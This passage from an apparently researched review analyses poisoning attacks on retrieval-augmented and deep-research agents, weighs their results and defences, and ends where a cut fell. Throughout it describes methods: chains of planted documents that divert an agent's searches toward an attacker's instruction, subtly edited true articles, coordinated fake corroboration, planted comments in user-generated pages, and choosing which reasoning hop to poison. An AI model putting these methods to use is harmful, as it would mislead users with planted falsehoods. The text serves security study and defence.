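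The comparison favours KidnapRAG in three ways. First, its published rates use the best of five chain lengths in each setting, while each rival had only one version. This makes little difference, since using three middle stages in every setting would still give an average of 51%. Second, every attack received five documents per sub-query, and KidnapRAG had its middle and final documents in addition, although one set of these serves all the questions. Third, Choi and colleagues built five of the rivals around KidnapRAG's final text, which they had written to follow earlier stages and which may have worked less well alone than an instruction written for a single document.

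### Putting the same text in one document

To test whether the sequence matters, Choi and colleagues merged the three kinds of document into one. Average ASR fell from 53% to 19%, with drops of 18 to 45 percentage points across all twelve settings. With ReAct running Qwen on HotpotQA, it fell from 39% to 12%.

The merged document has an advantage because the agent needs to retrieve it only once, while the separate documents work as intended only if the agent follows each diversion in turn. If each step only gave the agent another chance to escape the attack, separating the documents should have made the attack weaker. The success of the separate documents suggests that an agent is more likely to obey the final instruction after several searches that lead towards it. This is consistent with probes of the models' preferences, in which the agent's preference for the correct answer fell or failed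 to recover once it had read an opening document.

But the merged document is not a single-pass control, because the agent could still search again after reading it. It may also be badly designed, since it combines directions for further searches with an instruction to answer. Fake Completion also delivers its instruction in one document, and it reached 35% in the setting where the merged document reached 12%. So for Qwen, a better single document achieved nearly as much as the whole chain. No rival came close to the chain with Llama or the two WebThinker models, so the evidence that the steps themselves help the attacker is much stronger for those models.

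### How long should the chain be?

A second test varied the number of middle stages from none to four. With QwQ-32B on HotpotQA, ASR rose from 19% with no middle stages to 51% with three, then fell to 31% with four. The next table shows the results averaged over the three datasets.

| Middle stages | ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | ReAct, Llama-3.3-70B | WebThinker, QwQ-32B | WebThinker, DeepSeek-R1 | All four |
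|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 51% | 29% | 12% | 35% |
| 1 | 43% | 40% | 36% | 19% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 48% | 32% | 49% |
| 3 | 51% | 68% | 48% | 36% | 51% |
| 4 | 53% | 62% | 43% | 35% | 48% |

In the formula for a corrupted chain, extra steps help the attacker because one success is enough, but KidnapRAG works only if the agent keeps following its chain. If an agent followed each diversion 95% of the time, four middle stages would lose about a fifth of the runs (0.95⁴ is 0.81). A longer chain helps the attacker only if it raises the chance that the agent obeys at the end by enough to offset those losses. The rise followed by a plateau is what we'd expect if each new stage adds less benefit than the last but loses about the same share of runs.

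The 20-point fall for QwQ is less certain. Chance would not usually produce a fall that large with 100 questions, but going from three stages to four raised QwQ's ASR by two points on each of the other two datasets. A longer chain uses more of WebThinker's ten searches and limited context, and either could affect the result on some questions.

The jump between one stage and two is also hard to attribute to chain length alone, because the two-stage chain adds a particular middle document that may be unusually persuasive. A cleaner test would vary the number of stages while rotating which documents fill them.

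These results suggest that limiting the number of searches would weaken the attack without stopping it. With no middle stages, the agent needs only one diverted search to reach the final documents, and the attack still succeeds about a third of the time. The limit would also make the system worse at the multi-hop questions it was built to answer.

### When the chain leads nowhere

Removing the final documents reduced ASR to zero but left much of the loss in accuracy. For ReAct running Qwen on HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 68% to 24%, close to the 20% under the full attack. In all six ReAct settings, the diversion alone brought accuracy to within four points of the full attack's result, so an attacker who only wants wrong answers hardly needs the final documents.

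WebThinker was more resilient. With QwQ on HotpotQA, accuracy fell from 71% to 61% when the chain lacked its final documents and to 35% when it included them. The agent apparently often returned to the question when the chain had no conclusion. This is some evidence for the escape argument, although the same agent often followed the conclusion when there was one.

Repeated retrieval also gives a defender several chances to interrupt the attack. Choi and colleagues applied three defences at every step. Placing reminders of the task around the retrieved text lowered average ASR from 53% to 39%, marking the text as untrusted lowered it to 25%, and filtering suspicious passages lowered it to 29%. The effects varied widely between models. The reminders raised Llama's ASR on all three datasets, by up to 11 percentage points, while the filter cut QwQ's ASR on HotpotQA from 51% to 10%.

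### Misleading with true statements

Zhou and colleagues' attack, Salience Induction, exploits the retrieval loop by editing a genuine article so that the agent is more likely to pick the wrong entity from it. The attacker can move sentences, add emphasis, make statements sound more or less certain, and insert true sentences that link the wrong entity to the topic of the question. The attack doesn't invent a subject or give instructions.

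For one test question, the agent must name the home country of the stock exchange where the insurer AXA lists its shares. The article mentions both the New York Stock Exchange and Euronext Paris, and the correct choice in the benchmark is New York. The attacker adds a true sentence about Euronext Paris at the top of the article and inserts "reportedly" into the sentence that mentions New York. The agent then picks Euronext Paris and answers "France" instead of "United States".

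This example is weak evidence for the headline claim about the attack, because the unedited article supports France about as well as the United States. Human auditors judged the benchmark's listed answer correct for 97 of 100 sampled questions, but their criteria did not cover whether another answer was also correct. Ambiguity helps the attacker. The attack led to a wrong search on 96% of questions where the wrong entity had the same kind of relationship to the subject as the right one, and on 69% where the relationship was more distant. Even 69% is high, so ambiguous questions can't explain the whole result.

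Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, running ReAct, on 144 three-hop questions about finance and medicine. A second model proposed one edit at a time, and an automated check rejected edits that introduced false claims or instructions. After each accepted edit, the agent tried the question again. The process stopped when the agent first searched for a wrong entity or after six attempts. The attacker could change up to 30% of the text but changed 8.4% on average.

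The agent searched for a wrong entity on 83.3% of the questions and for the attacker's chosen entity on 52.1%. Inserted linking sentences mattered most, and without them the wrong-entity rate fell by 25 points. Reordering and changes of tone alone still redirected the agent on 19 of 50 development questions.

The main test looked up articles by matching searches to their titles, so the edited articles easily reached the model. With an ordinary vector-based retriever, the rate of wrong searches was 68% when the retriever returned one article, 75% with three and 82% with ten. The edits therefore did little to stop the articles from ranking well.

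### From a wrong search to a wrong answer

Only 63.2% of the questions ended in a wrong answer, so carry-through was between 56% and 76%. The upper figure assumes that all 91 wrong answers followed one of the 120 wrong searches. The lower figure assumes that all 24 questions without a wrong search also ended in wrong answers, which leaves 67 that followed a wrong search.

The agent therefore gave the correct answer on at least 29 questions where it had searched for a wrong entity. It may have corrected the mistake, never accepted the wrong entity, or reached the right answer through the wrong entity by chance.

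The gap is not a reliable measure of how often agents correct themselves. Zhou and colleagues counted wrong searches by stopping each run at the first one, but they do not explain how those runs then produced final answers. If the agents kept searching, the gap gives some information about recovery. If they had to answer immediately, they had little chance to recover, and some may have answered from what they learned in training.

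The experiment doesn't test the cascade formula either. All the questions have three hops, so the results can't show whether risk rises with the number of hops, and there is no single-pass system for comparison. A control could give GPT-5.1 all three articles at once, with the same edits, and ask it to answer without searching. If it made fewer mistakes than the ReAct agent, we could attribute more of the damage to the loop.

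### Reusing the edits on other agents

Zhou and colleagues then gave the edited articles, unchanged, to two other agent designs. Reflexion has the agent review its own run before settling on an answer. A tool-calling agent issues its searches in a fixed format. With GPT-5.1, the rate of wrong searches was 61.7% for Reflexion and 59.4% for tool calling. Across four other models and all three designs, it ranged from 48% to 68%.

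These results don't show that reviewing a run protects the agent. The review happens only if the first pass contains no wrong search, so it can't correct one. The first pass is also identical to ReAct's, so with the same model and articles we'd expect close to 83% wrong searches before any review. The fall to 62% is therefore puzzling.

The way the attack was tuned may explain some of this. In the ReAct figure, a question counts as a success if any attempt during editing produced a wrong search. If the model's behaviour varies slightly between runs, some of those successes won't happen again. The Reflexion test used the finished edits on a fresh run, so its 62% may be closer to what a second ReAct run would have shown. Zhou and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, which should limit this variation but may not remove it.

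The edits were tuned on ReAct, so the lower rates on other designs also don't fairly measure how vulnerable those designs are. An attacker who tuned new edits against a tool-calling agent would probably do better. *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer* (2025) describes another attack that uses true text. It changes a document's style so that agents reason too much or too little, and the paper finds that designs such as Reflexion are susceptible.

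### Must the attacker know the sub-queries?

One objection to the KidnapRAG results is that the attacker knew too much about the agent's searches. In the main test, the attacker wrote the opening documents to match sub-queries seen in an earlier run. Some commercial products display their searches, but a later run can word them differently. The ReAct tests used settings that make a model give almost the same output each time, so the agent's first query under attack would nearly always match one the attacker had seen.

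Choi and colleagues partly answer this by repeating the WebThinker tests with the reasoning and sub-queries hidden from the attacker.

| Model and dataset | ASR with visible sub-queries | ASR with hidden sub-queries |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, HotpotQA | 51% | 38% |
| QwQ-32B, MuSiQue | 57% | 30% |
| QwQ-32B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1, HotpotQA | 23% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-R1, MuSiQue | 53% | 33% |
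| DeepSeek-R1, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39% | 24% |

The attack's average success rate falls from 45% to 31%, but no competing attack reported for this test exceeded 14%. The attack still works because only the first document has to match a query the agent chose itself. The planted text suggests each later query, so the attacker already knows what it is likely to be.

The objection still partly holds. Choi and colleagues don't explain how they targeted the opening documents without seeing the sub-queries. If they used the user's question, the result depends on the agent's early searches resembling that question, and the attacker still has to know it in advance. They also left ReAct out of this test. A ReAct agent may begin with a query as short as "Lost Gravity", which could be harder to match from the question alone.

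Salience Induction requires less knowledge of how the agent will word its queries, because the attacker edits the article on the entity the agent is likely to look up, and almost any sensible query will find that article. But to tune the edits, the attacker has to run the agent repeatedly and watch what it searches for next. Without tuning on the target agent, the attacker would have to reuse existing edits, which still caused a wrong search about half the time or more.

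### A whole chain of evidence in one document

*One Shot Dominance* (2025) takes almost the opposite approach to KidnapRAG. Its attack, AuthChain, plants one document that covers every entity in the question and the relationships between them, so the agent doesn't have to follow a trail. The document also includes apparent endorsements from authoritative institutions. For Lost Gravity, such a document might state that Zamperla built the coaster, that Zamperla is an Italian company and that Italy is therefore the country of manufacture.

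AuthChain succeeded on 85% to 90% of HotpotQA questions across six models, averaging 87.0%. Success meant that the model's answer contained the attacker's chosen false answer. *PoisonedRAG*, also limited to one document, averaged about 60%. AuthChain did better on these multi-hop questions than on Natural Questions (77.8%) or MS MARCO (81.5%). One reason may be that a single search for a multi-hop question often returns genuine passages that cover only part of the question, while the planted document appears to answer all of it.

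These tests all used a single search that returned five documents, so they don't show how AuthChain performs under multi-step retrieval. The "multi-turn" test added three rounds of earlier conversation but no further searches. GPT-3.5's ASR on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61% in that test, perhaps because the conversation contained support for the correct answer. Paraphrasing the questions made little difference, which is weak evidence that the attack would still work when the system writes its own queries.

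An attack that splits its text between documents can also work in a single step. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) divide support for one false claim among five documents that look harmless individually. Their attack works better when a single search returns more documents, because more of the pieces then reach the model together. IRCoT could assemble the same pieces over several searches, since it keeps the paragraphs it collects. Self-ask passes on only short answers, so the pieces might never appear together.

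AuthChain's document could transfer to multi-step systems better than a *PoisonedRAG* passage, because it answers the intermediate questions as well as the final one. A system that searched only for who made Lost Gravity would find "Zamperla" in it. However, a later search could contradict any of the links the document states. The attack already succeeds 87% of the time on HotpotQA with single-pass retrieval, so multi-step retrieval could raise its success rate by at most 13 points but could lower it by far more.

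## Tests on web-search and deep-research agents

An agent on the open web can usually look for another source when it doubts what it has read, but further searches can lead it back to the attacker's pages. HAE-GEO, the shopping benchmark by Bi and colleagues, includes the closest thing to a paired test of whether further searching helps.

### Many searches against one

The benchmark's questions are in Chinese and cover eight kinds of product, from sunscreen to travel agencies. Half ask for a comparison or recommendation, and the other half ask the agent to verify something, such as whether a brand is reliable. The collection holds about 72,000 genuine web pages and 770 planted ones, an average of five for each of 154 invented brands.

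For the paired test, Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B answered the same questions under two protocols. In the multi-turn version, the agent could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. In the single-search version, the agent received the full text of the top-ranked pages and had to answer immediately. Each model ran with both a standard prompt and a cautious one that warned about fake brands and promotional articles.

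The multi-turn agents endorsed invented brands less often in all four combinations of model and prompt, with the largest reduction for Qwen. The reduction also held among questions where the agent encountered planted material under both protocols. This is the best evidence so far for dilution on the web, but the protection is far from complete. With many turns and the standard prompt, Qwen still endorsed an invented brand in 27% to 45% of exposed runs, depending on the level of attack, and Kimi did so in about a third.

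Bi and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises after exposure and not just from avoiding planted pages. But they count an agent as exposed even if it only sees the brand name in a page title. The single-search agent receives whole pages, while the multi-turn agent can read the title and leave the page unopened. Comparing only the runs in which both agents read a planted page would show how much of the benefit comes from choosing what to open.

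The multi-turn agents were not clearly better at recognising what was wrong with the planted evidence. Their scores on this changed only modestly, and the confidence intervals for the changes often included zero. Their answers were also no more useful to the shopper, and in some conditions were less useful.

### A benefit with very little checking

Agents rarely checked suspicious claims, so checking is probably not the main reason that further searching helps. Across all ten agents in the main evaluation, only about 2% of exposed runs under the standard prompt included a strict verification, in which the agent looks for independent evidence about the brand and opens a new page from a genuine source. The cautious prompt raised this to 17%.

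At a rate of 2%, such checks could account for at most about two percentage points of any fall in endorsements, but Bi and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial. The 2% is an average over ten models, so the two models in the paired test may have checked more often. Recovery after adopting a false claim is even rarer. Under the standard prompt, only six runs in the whole evaluation adopted an invented brand and then verified it. Under the cautious prompt, 23 runs did, and 17 of those ended in recovery.

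Even the recovery label can be wrong. In one published example, an agent investigating an invented power-bank brand complained that a web page kept recommending the brand. The software mistook this description of the page for the agent's own recommendation, so it recorded a recovery from a belief the agent may never have held.

Several explanations of the benefit remain possible, and more than one may be true:

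- Searches that find nothing may be informative. An invented brand has no genuine test reports or company registration, so an agent that looks for them may come away suspicious. This doesn't count as verification unless the agent also opens a new, genuine page.
- Genuine brands may crowd out the invented one. More searching turns up more products to recommend, and the agent can leave a fake brand off its list without ever doubting it. If so, the benefit should be larger for recommendation questions than for verification questions.
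- The agent gets more chances to think. With the search tools unchanged, turning on explicit reasoning cut the endorsement rates of the same two models by 9 to 20 points. A control could give the single-search agent several rounds of reasoning before it answers.
- The agent may simply recommend less. The flat or lower usefulness scores fit this explanation, though they don't establish it.

Only the first of these is close to the usual escape argument, in which the agent finds a reason to reject the false claim.

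### Do agents that search more do better?

The ten-agent data allow a rougher comparison. The next table gives the average number of searches and page openings per question, and the share of exposed runs that endorsed an invented brand, averaged over the three levels of attack. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard prompt and the second for the cautious one.

| Model | Searches and pages opened | Endorsement rate |
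|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 10.7 → 14.0 | 41% → 34% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 11.8 → 14.9 | 43% → 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.0 → 8.4 | 40% → 23% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 8.9 → 11.0 | 39% → 29% |
| Kimi-K3 | 10.8 → 12.7 | 35% → 18% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 55% → 40% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10.3 → 11.7 | 35% → 24% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.5 → 8.4 | 62% → 37% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 5.4 → 6.2 | 63% → 46% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6.8 → 7.5 | 63% → 51% |

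Under the standard prompt, three of the four models that searched least had endorsement rates above 60%, while the six that searched more ranged from 35% to 55%. The extra searching may not explain the lower rates, since models that search more may also judge evidence better, and Claude did fairly well with only six calls.

Comparing the two prompts is more informative because the model stays the same. Every model searched more and endorsed fewer invented brands under the cautious prompt, but MiniMax-M3 and GPT-5.6-sol added the most calls, over three per question, and improved the least. Qwen3.5-397B added about one call and improved by 25 points. The cautious prompt probably helped more by changing how models judged pages than by making them look at more pages.

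Neither comparison isolates the effect of the search budget, because every multi-turn agent in the benchmark had the same ten-round limit. Testing one model with limits of one, two, four and eight rounds, while keeping its page-reading method the same, would show whether the benefit comes with the second search or keeps growing with further searches.

### One false document in a long investigation

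Zhu and colleagues' results give much less support to the view that searching protects an agent. They gave 100 research tasks to two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three models. For every task, they invented a false conclusion and wrote documents to support it. One task was to find out how to model an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is uncertain. For that task, they wrote that a new version of a chemistry program had a command that solved the problem, and they cited made-up accuracy figures.

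Without these documents, no report reached the false conclusion. When the search results included one of them, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed the conclusion, and further documents added little. Reports that only mentioned or rebutted the claim did not count as endorsements. The systems could read the genuine web without limit, but being able to search further was not enough to prevent these endorsements.

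The study has no version in which the agent searches only once, so this result doesn't show that the long investigation made matters worse. The planted documents were also unusually persuasive, since the standard ones looked like research papers from eminent institutions. When Zhu and colleagues compared styles using three documents per task, paper-like documents succeeded 61.0% of the time and social-media posts 37.5%. Some of the false claims also concerned things that don't exist, which genuine sources seldom deny. A search for the non-existent command would return the planted document and little else on the subject.

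The timing results, in which documents that arrived just before the report was written did about twice as much damage as those that arrived at the start, are better evidence that later research helps. In both cases the documents were certain to appear in the agent's search results, either in its first list or its last. The difference was largest for WebThinker, which adopted the false conclusion in 27.7% of reports when the documents came first and 87.7% when they came last. For DeerFlow the figures were 53.3% and 83.3%. (Documents introduced midway had to rank well in an ordinary search to be seen, so the 44.2% for that stage is less comparable.)

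Later research could make an early false document less influential without refuting it. WebThinker compresses what it reads into a memory and drafts its report section by section, so an early finding may drop out whether or not it is true. Planting a true but obscure finding at the same two points would help show whether the agent corrects false findings or just forgets them. If the true finding disappeared as often as the false one, forgetting would explain much of the early false documents' failure.

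The models running the research systems could recognise the documents as misleading when asked to check them, but still built reports around them. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search access had each classified it as misleading, and those five included all three models that ran the research systems. This fits the low verification rate in HAE-GEO. An agent with a research task searches mostly for material to answer the question, and much less for reasons to distrust what it already has.

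In another test, a second agent checked DeerFlow's finished report, searching for evidence on each important claim and correcting or removing what it could not support. This reduced the share of reports with the false conclusion from 60–76%, depending on the model, to 20–58%. For Intern-S1-Pro, the weakest of the three models, combining this check with a cautionary prompt left the rate at 62%, slightly worse than either measure alone. The checking agent searched the same polluted collection, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that it sometimes retrieved the false documents again and accepted them.

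### When searches lead back to the same pages

In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often research systems retrieve pages that anyone, including an attacker, can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. User-generated pages made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved, and the same ones kept coming up. One YouTube page appeared for all 11 differently worded questions in a product comparison.

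For each system and topic, they then took the user-generated page that had come up most often and added about 13 words recommending something fictitious, such as a restaurant in Austin. They changed only the search results the system received, so nothing false went online. If the system's searches didn't return the page, the attack had no effect.

| System | Different pages retrieved per question | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Reports naming the fake item, among those runs | Reports naming the fake item, all runs |
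|---|---|---|---|---|
| STORM | 28.4 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| Co-STORM | 12.5 | 61% | 51% | 31% |
| OmniThink | 5.9 | 57% | 38% | 22% |

The system that retrieved the most pages was also the most likely to retrieve the altered one, and its reports named the fake item most often. STORM read nearly five times as many pages as OmniThink, but the extra reading didn't make it less likely to repeat the planted recommendation after retrieving the altered page. Three systems are too few to establish a trend, and they differ in other ways. OmniThink, for instance, selects only the passages most similar to each section of its report, which seems to have filtered out some of the planted text.

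Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov argue that searching many times amplifies the attack because one comment can influence answers to a whole family of questions. That would increase the number of users affected, but it doesn't show that any one user would be safer with a single search, since a popular Reddit thread may also rank highly for the user's original question. Zhang et al. measured how often pages recurred across questions, not within a single investigation.

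The exposure rates also reflect an advantage for the attacker, who chose the target page using records of the system's earlier searches. Exposure was much lower with more varied questions. In a test on 460 questions about medical supplements, the altered text reached the system in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of reports named the non-existent compound.

The attack weakened somewhat when the systems read more of each page. In the main test they saw only short search snippets, and planted words made up a large part of that text. In another version they received whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. Planted text was then at most 4% of what they retrieved, but 30% to 53% of the reports exposed to it still named the fake item. This was 9 to 12 points lower than with snippets, with three altered pages per topic in both versions. The drop is small for such a large change in the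 share of planted text, although the longer planted text may have been more persuasive.

Commercial products may draw on different sources. On the same questions, user-generated pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports and 0.4% of those in OpenAI Deep Research's. These figures don't measure how easily an attacker could mislead either product. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of such agents and found none that had tested a poisoning attack on a commercial product from start to finish. Zhu and colleagues did test Gemini, but they supplied the false documents through its interface for local files, so the product didn't have to find them on the web.

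### False corroboration

A careful agent could notice that a Reddit comment it retrieves three times is still only one source. The agent would find it harder to notice that several seemingly independent pages supporting a claim all come from the attacker. Ordinary cross-checking then makes the agent more confident in the false claim.

HAE-GEO studies this with three levels of attack. At the first level, the planted pages only assert that the invented brand is good. The second level puts the claim into plausible guides and reviews. The third adds ratings, certifications and test reports, and spreads them over pages that look like separate sources. All three levels use the same number of planted pages.

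Bi and colleagues revised the third level because early versions aroused suspicion. Pages full of words like "official" and "certified" read like advertising, and repeated wording revealed that the pages were coordinated. When one page contained all the support, an agent could dismiss it by rejecting that page. The final version used few such words, varied the phrasing and spread the evidence across pages, so an agent that rejected one page would still find support in the others.

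Under the standard prompt, endorsement averaged 43% at the first level, 48% at the second and 51% at the third. Scores for recognising unreliable evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.33 out of 2. The cautious prompt lowered endorsement at every level, but the rate still rose from 29% at the first to 39% at the third. Agents verified claims in about 17% of exposed runs at each level, so a drop in checking doesn't explain the higher failure rate. However, the levels differ in the kinds of page as well as in corroboration, and some models did worse at the second level than at the third.

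One of the published runs shows how further searching can make things worse. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose between three brands of children's shoes, two of which were invented. Over five rounds, the agent made eight searches and opened five pages, including what looked like independent press comparisons. Several of the searches were for Nanga, the real brand, but they found nothing. The agent told the user that it had reliable information only on the other two brands and recommended choosing between them based on the child's age. It had set Nanga aside because it lacked information about it, and it trusted the invented brands because it had found planted pages about them.

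A planted page can also end the search early. In a blog post, Salesforce describes an attack in which one well-placed document leads an agent to stop exploring and explain what it has just read.

How much an attacker needs to plant depends on how the agent searches. *SafeSearch* (2025) tested agents on 300 cases involving unreliable search results, including misinformation and hidden instructions, and found that reminding them to be careful gave only limited protection. According to Luo and colleagues, each test inserted one unreliable website, and the agents included fixed search workflows, tool-calling agents and deep-research systems. The highest attack success rate was 90.5%, so one site can be enough in the worst case, but this maximum doesn't show whether the deep-research systems did better than the simpler designs.

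Luo and colleagues also describe Breadcrumbing, an attack based on the observation that agents often dilute a single planted page when they follow up and cross-check. The attacker adds one result to every search the agent makes and coordinates these results to support each other, which makes the attack significantly more successful. Ten searches bring in ten planted results, so a longer investigation gives the agent both more genuine evidence and more false corroboration. Luo and colleagues conclude that studies should measure an attacker's strength by the number of results planted per search, not by the total. Few attackers could carry out this attack, because it requires control over part of the search results, for example through advertising slots or a compromised search tool.

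## Which step is most exploitable

An attacker who can plant only a few passages has to choose which hop to aim them at, and there is an argument for each of these choices:

- The first hop, because an error there redirects every later search.
- The last hop, because a passage read there can state the attacker's answer directly and leaves the system the least time to correct it.
- The weakest hop, wherever it lies, because an attack works best where a plausible rival could replace the right entity and few clean passages name the right one.

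In the Lost Gravity example, a planted passage naming Zamperla as the builder attacks the first hop, and one placing Mack Rides in Italy attacks the last.

The claim that the weakest hop is the most exploitable is true by definition if "weakest" means the hop where attacks succeed most often. It is useful only if an attacker or defender can tell in advance which hop that is.

### When each answer is right

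If the attacker poisons only hop i, the chance of success is again e_i × a_i × c_i, the product of exposure, adoption and carry-through.

The main advantage of targeting the first hop is that an attacker who knows the user's question can predict the first query fairly well, because the system writes it from that question alone. The disadvantage is that the false claim then has to survive every later step.

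At the last hop, no later step can discard the claim, so carry-through is 1. But exposure now depends on the system getting the earlier hops right. If it identifies Mack Rides in 80% of runs, a planted passage about Mack Rides will seldom reach the model in the other 20%. With k as the last hop, the first hop is the better target when:

e₁ × a₁ × c₁ > e_k × a_k

The numbers in the next table are invented to show how each answer can be right.

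| Question | Hop poisoned | e | a | c | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscure ride, well-known maker | First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43% |
| | Last | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 18% |
| Last clause is enough to find the answer | First | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 16% |
| | Last | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1 | 42% |
| Three hops, with an ambiguous middle one | First | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 13% |
| | Middle | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 39% |
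| | Last | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1 | 18% |

When a ride is obscure, little clean text contradicts a false claim about who made it, while many sources give the real maker's country. If the question's last clause is enough to find the answer, the system can get the first hop wrong and still answer correctly, so first-hop errors seldom carry through. In the three-hop question, the middle hop is the most exploitable because the model has trouble telling the right entity from its rival.

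An attacker who would accept any wrong answer also has more reason to target the first hop, because this raises c₁, while carry-through at the last hop is already 1.

### Evidence on early and late steps

The best evidence for attacking early comes from research agents that search before they plan. In *FORGE*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that uses its first search results to plan its subtasks. They planted documents that together argued for a false narrative. If the agent created a subtask about that narrative, its next search would tend to retrieve more of the planted documents.

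Damage was measured as the share of the report's claims that matched the planted ones, with claims that framed the whole topic weighted more heavily than single facts. With five planted documents competing against real web results, the share averaged 26.4% over 25 queries. In a separate test on ten queries, reminding the agent of the original question whenever it planned follow-up research cut the share from 38.5% to 18.3%, which suggests that follow-up questions drifting off topic cause much of the harm.

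But more rounds of research didn't make the reports steadily worse. With three planted documents, the share stayed between 13% and 16% at every depth tested. We'd expect it to rise with depth if early errors kept compounding. The planted documents could also appear in the search for any subtask, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the first search.

The evidence for attacking late has a similar gap. False documents misled Zhu and colleagues' agents about twice as often when the documents arrived just before the agents wrote their report. However, those documents supported the final conclusion whenever they arrived, while a first-hop passage supports only an intermediate fact. The result therefore doesn't show that the last fact in a chain is the easiest to falsify. Removing KidnapRAG's final documents weakened the attack more than removing its opening ones, but Choi and colleagues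 had put the attacker's response in the final documents.

### A direct comparison from 2021

In *Reasoning Chain Based Adversarial Attack for Multi-hop Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared attacks on different hops. They altered the part of a HotpotQA question that corresponds to one hop, turned the result into a statement with a fake answer, and inserted it into the paragraphs the model reads.

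One question asks which island lies 808 nautical miles northwest of the capital of Hawaii, and the answer is Laysan. The attack on the second hop kept "the capital of Hawaii" and changed the rest, which produced a clumsy sentence about an "island of Guangzhou" to the southwest.

The next table gives results for DFGN, a question-answering model that links entities in a graph, on questions where it must first find a bridge entity. These questions make up about half of the test set. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer.

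| Part of the question altered in the distractor | Exact match |
|---|---|
| No distractor | 54.8 |
| First hop | 16.4 |
| Second hop | 17.1 |
| Both hops | 28.5 |

(The paper also gives an unattacked score of 65.3 for a larger group that adds questions whose answer must meet two separate conditions. That can't be right if the two groups score 54.8 and 52.2 on their own, as the paper also reports.)

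Each distractor cut the score by more than two thirds. The two scores differ by 0.7 points, or about 26 of roughly 3,700 questions, which is too small a gap to establish that the first hop is more exploitable. The comparison also relies on a model to mark where one hop ends and the next begins, and the model often got the boundary at least partly wrong.

The labels are a little misleading too. The first-hop distractor gives a fake final answer, not a false bridge entity, in a sentence that changes the question's first clause and keeps the second word for word. Ding and colleagues suspect that this explains its slight advantage, since a model that matches words from the last clause will find them in the distractor. Altering both hops did the least damage, probably because the sentence then had less in common with the question. That distractor was also one sentence with one fake answer, so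 the result doesn't show what would happen if an attacker planted separate passages for the two hops.

The biggest limitation is that DFGN received its paragraphs along with the question and never searched. Exposure was certain in every condition and no query could be misdirected, so the experiment could not test the main argument for attacking the first hop. It mostly measures adoption, in a model much older than those that run today's search agents.

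### When the last clause gives the answer away

Some questions that appear to need two hops can be answered with one. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) gives the example of a question about what the IFFHS, a football statistics body, voted the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel to be in 1992. A model is meant to identify the father, Peter Schmeichel, and then find his award, "World's Best Goalkeeper". But only one of the supplied documents mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching those words without knowing who the father is.

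Jiang and Bansal call this a reasoning shortcut, and found one in 26 of the 50 bridge questions they sampled from HotpotQA. To block the shortcuts, they added documents that changed both the subject and the answer, such as one in which somebody else was voted "World's Best Defender". The original answer was still correct, because that person isn't Kasper's father, but a standard model's exact-match score fell from 42.3 to 26.7. The score fell less, from 43.1 to 34.0, when the model was also trained to pick out the sentences that support the answer.

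If a question has a shortcut, poisoning the first hop may not change the final answer. A system that accepts a false claim about who Kasper's father is could still search for the 1992 vote, find the article on Peter Schmeichel and answer correctly. This is especially likely with IRCoT, because its first query is the whole question and it keeps what that query returns. An evaluator who looked only at final answers might then wrongly conclude that the system had rejected the false claim.

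A shortcut also makes the last hop easier to attack, because the planted passage about the 1992 vote can reach the model even if the earlier hop returned the wrong father or none at all.

Shortcuts are probably less common when a system has to search. HotpotQA's standard test supplies ten documents, and often only one of them matches the last clause of the question. In a corpus of millions, many more documents could match it. In the Lost Gravity question, the words "in what country" would not distinguish an article about Mack Rides from articles about other ride makers.

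### Correct answers with wrong hops

A correct final answer therefore doesn't prove that the system got each hop right. Tang, Ng and Tung (2020) tested this in *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* by splitting 1,000 HotpotQA questions into two sub-questions each. Human annotators checked the splits, and three question-answering models then answered the full questions and the sub-questions separately.

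Models got at least one sub-question wrong for 49.8% to 60.4% of the full questions they answered correctly. For example, one model was asked when Guns N' Roses performed a promo for a film starring Arnold Schwarzenegger as a former New York police detective. It correctly answered 1999, but when asked which film this was, it chose *True Lies* instead of *End of Days*.

The most common pattern was to get only the first sub-question wrong.

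| Model | Full question correct | Full question correct, only first sub-question wrong | Share of correct answers with any sub-question wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 58.1% | 17.9% | 60.4% |
| DecompRC | 63.1% | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| CogQA | 53.2% | 17.8% | 49.8% |

Some of these errors are only differences in wording, such as a missing word in a film title. When Tang and colleagues accepted close matches, the last column fell to between 38% and 49%, but the share of questions where only the first hop was wrong barely changed. A model might also fail a sub-question asked separately but still resolve that hop when it reads the full question, so the figures don't prove that it took a shortcut each time.

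These models all answered from supplied text. An experiment on first-hop attacks against a search agent should record which entity the agent searches for next, as Zhou and colleagues do, as well as the final answer.

### What makes a hop weak

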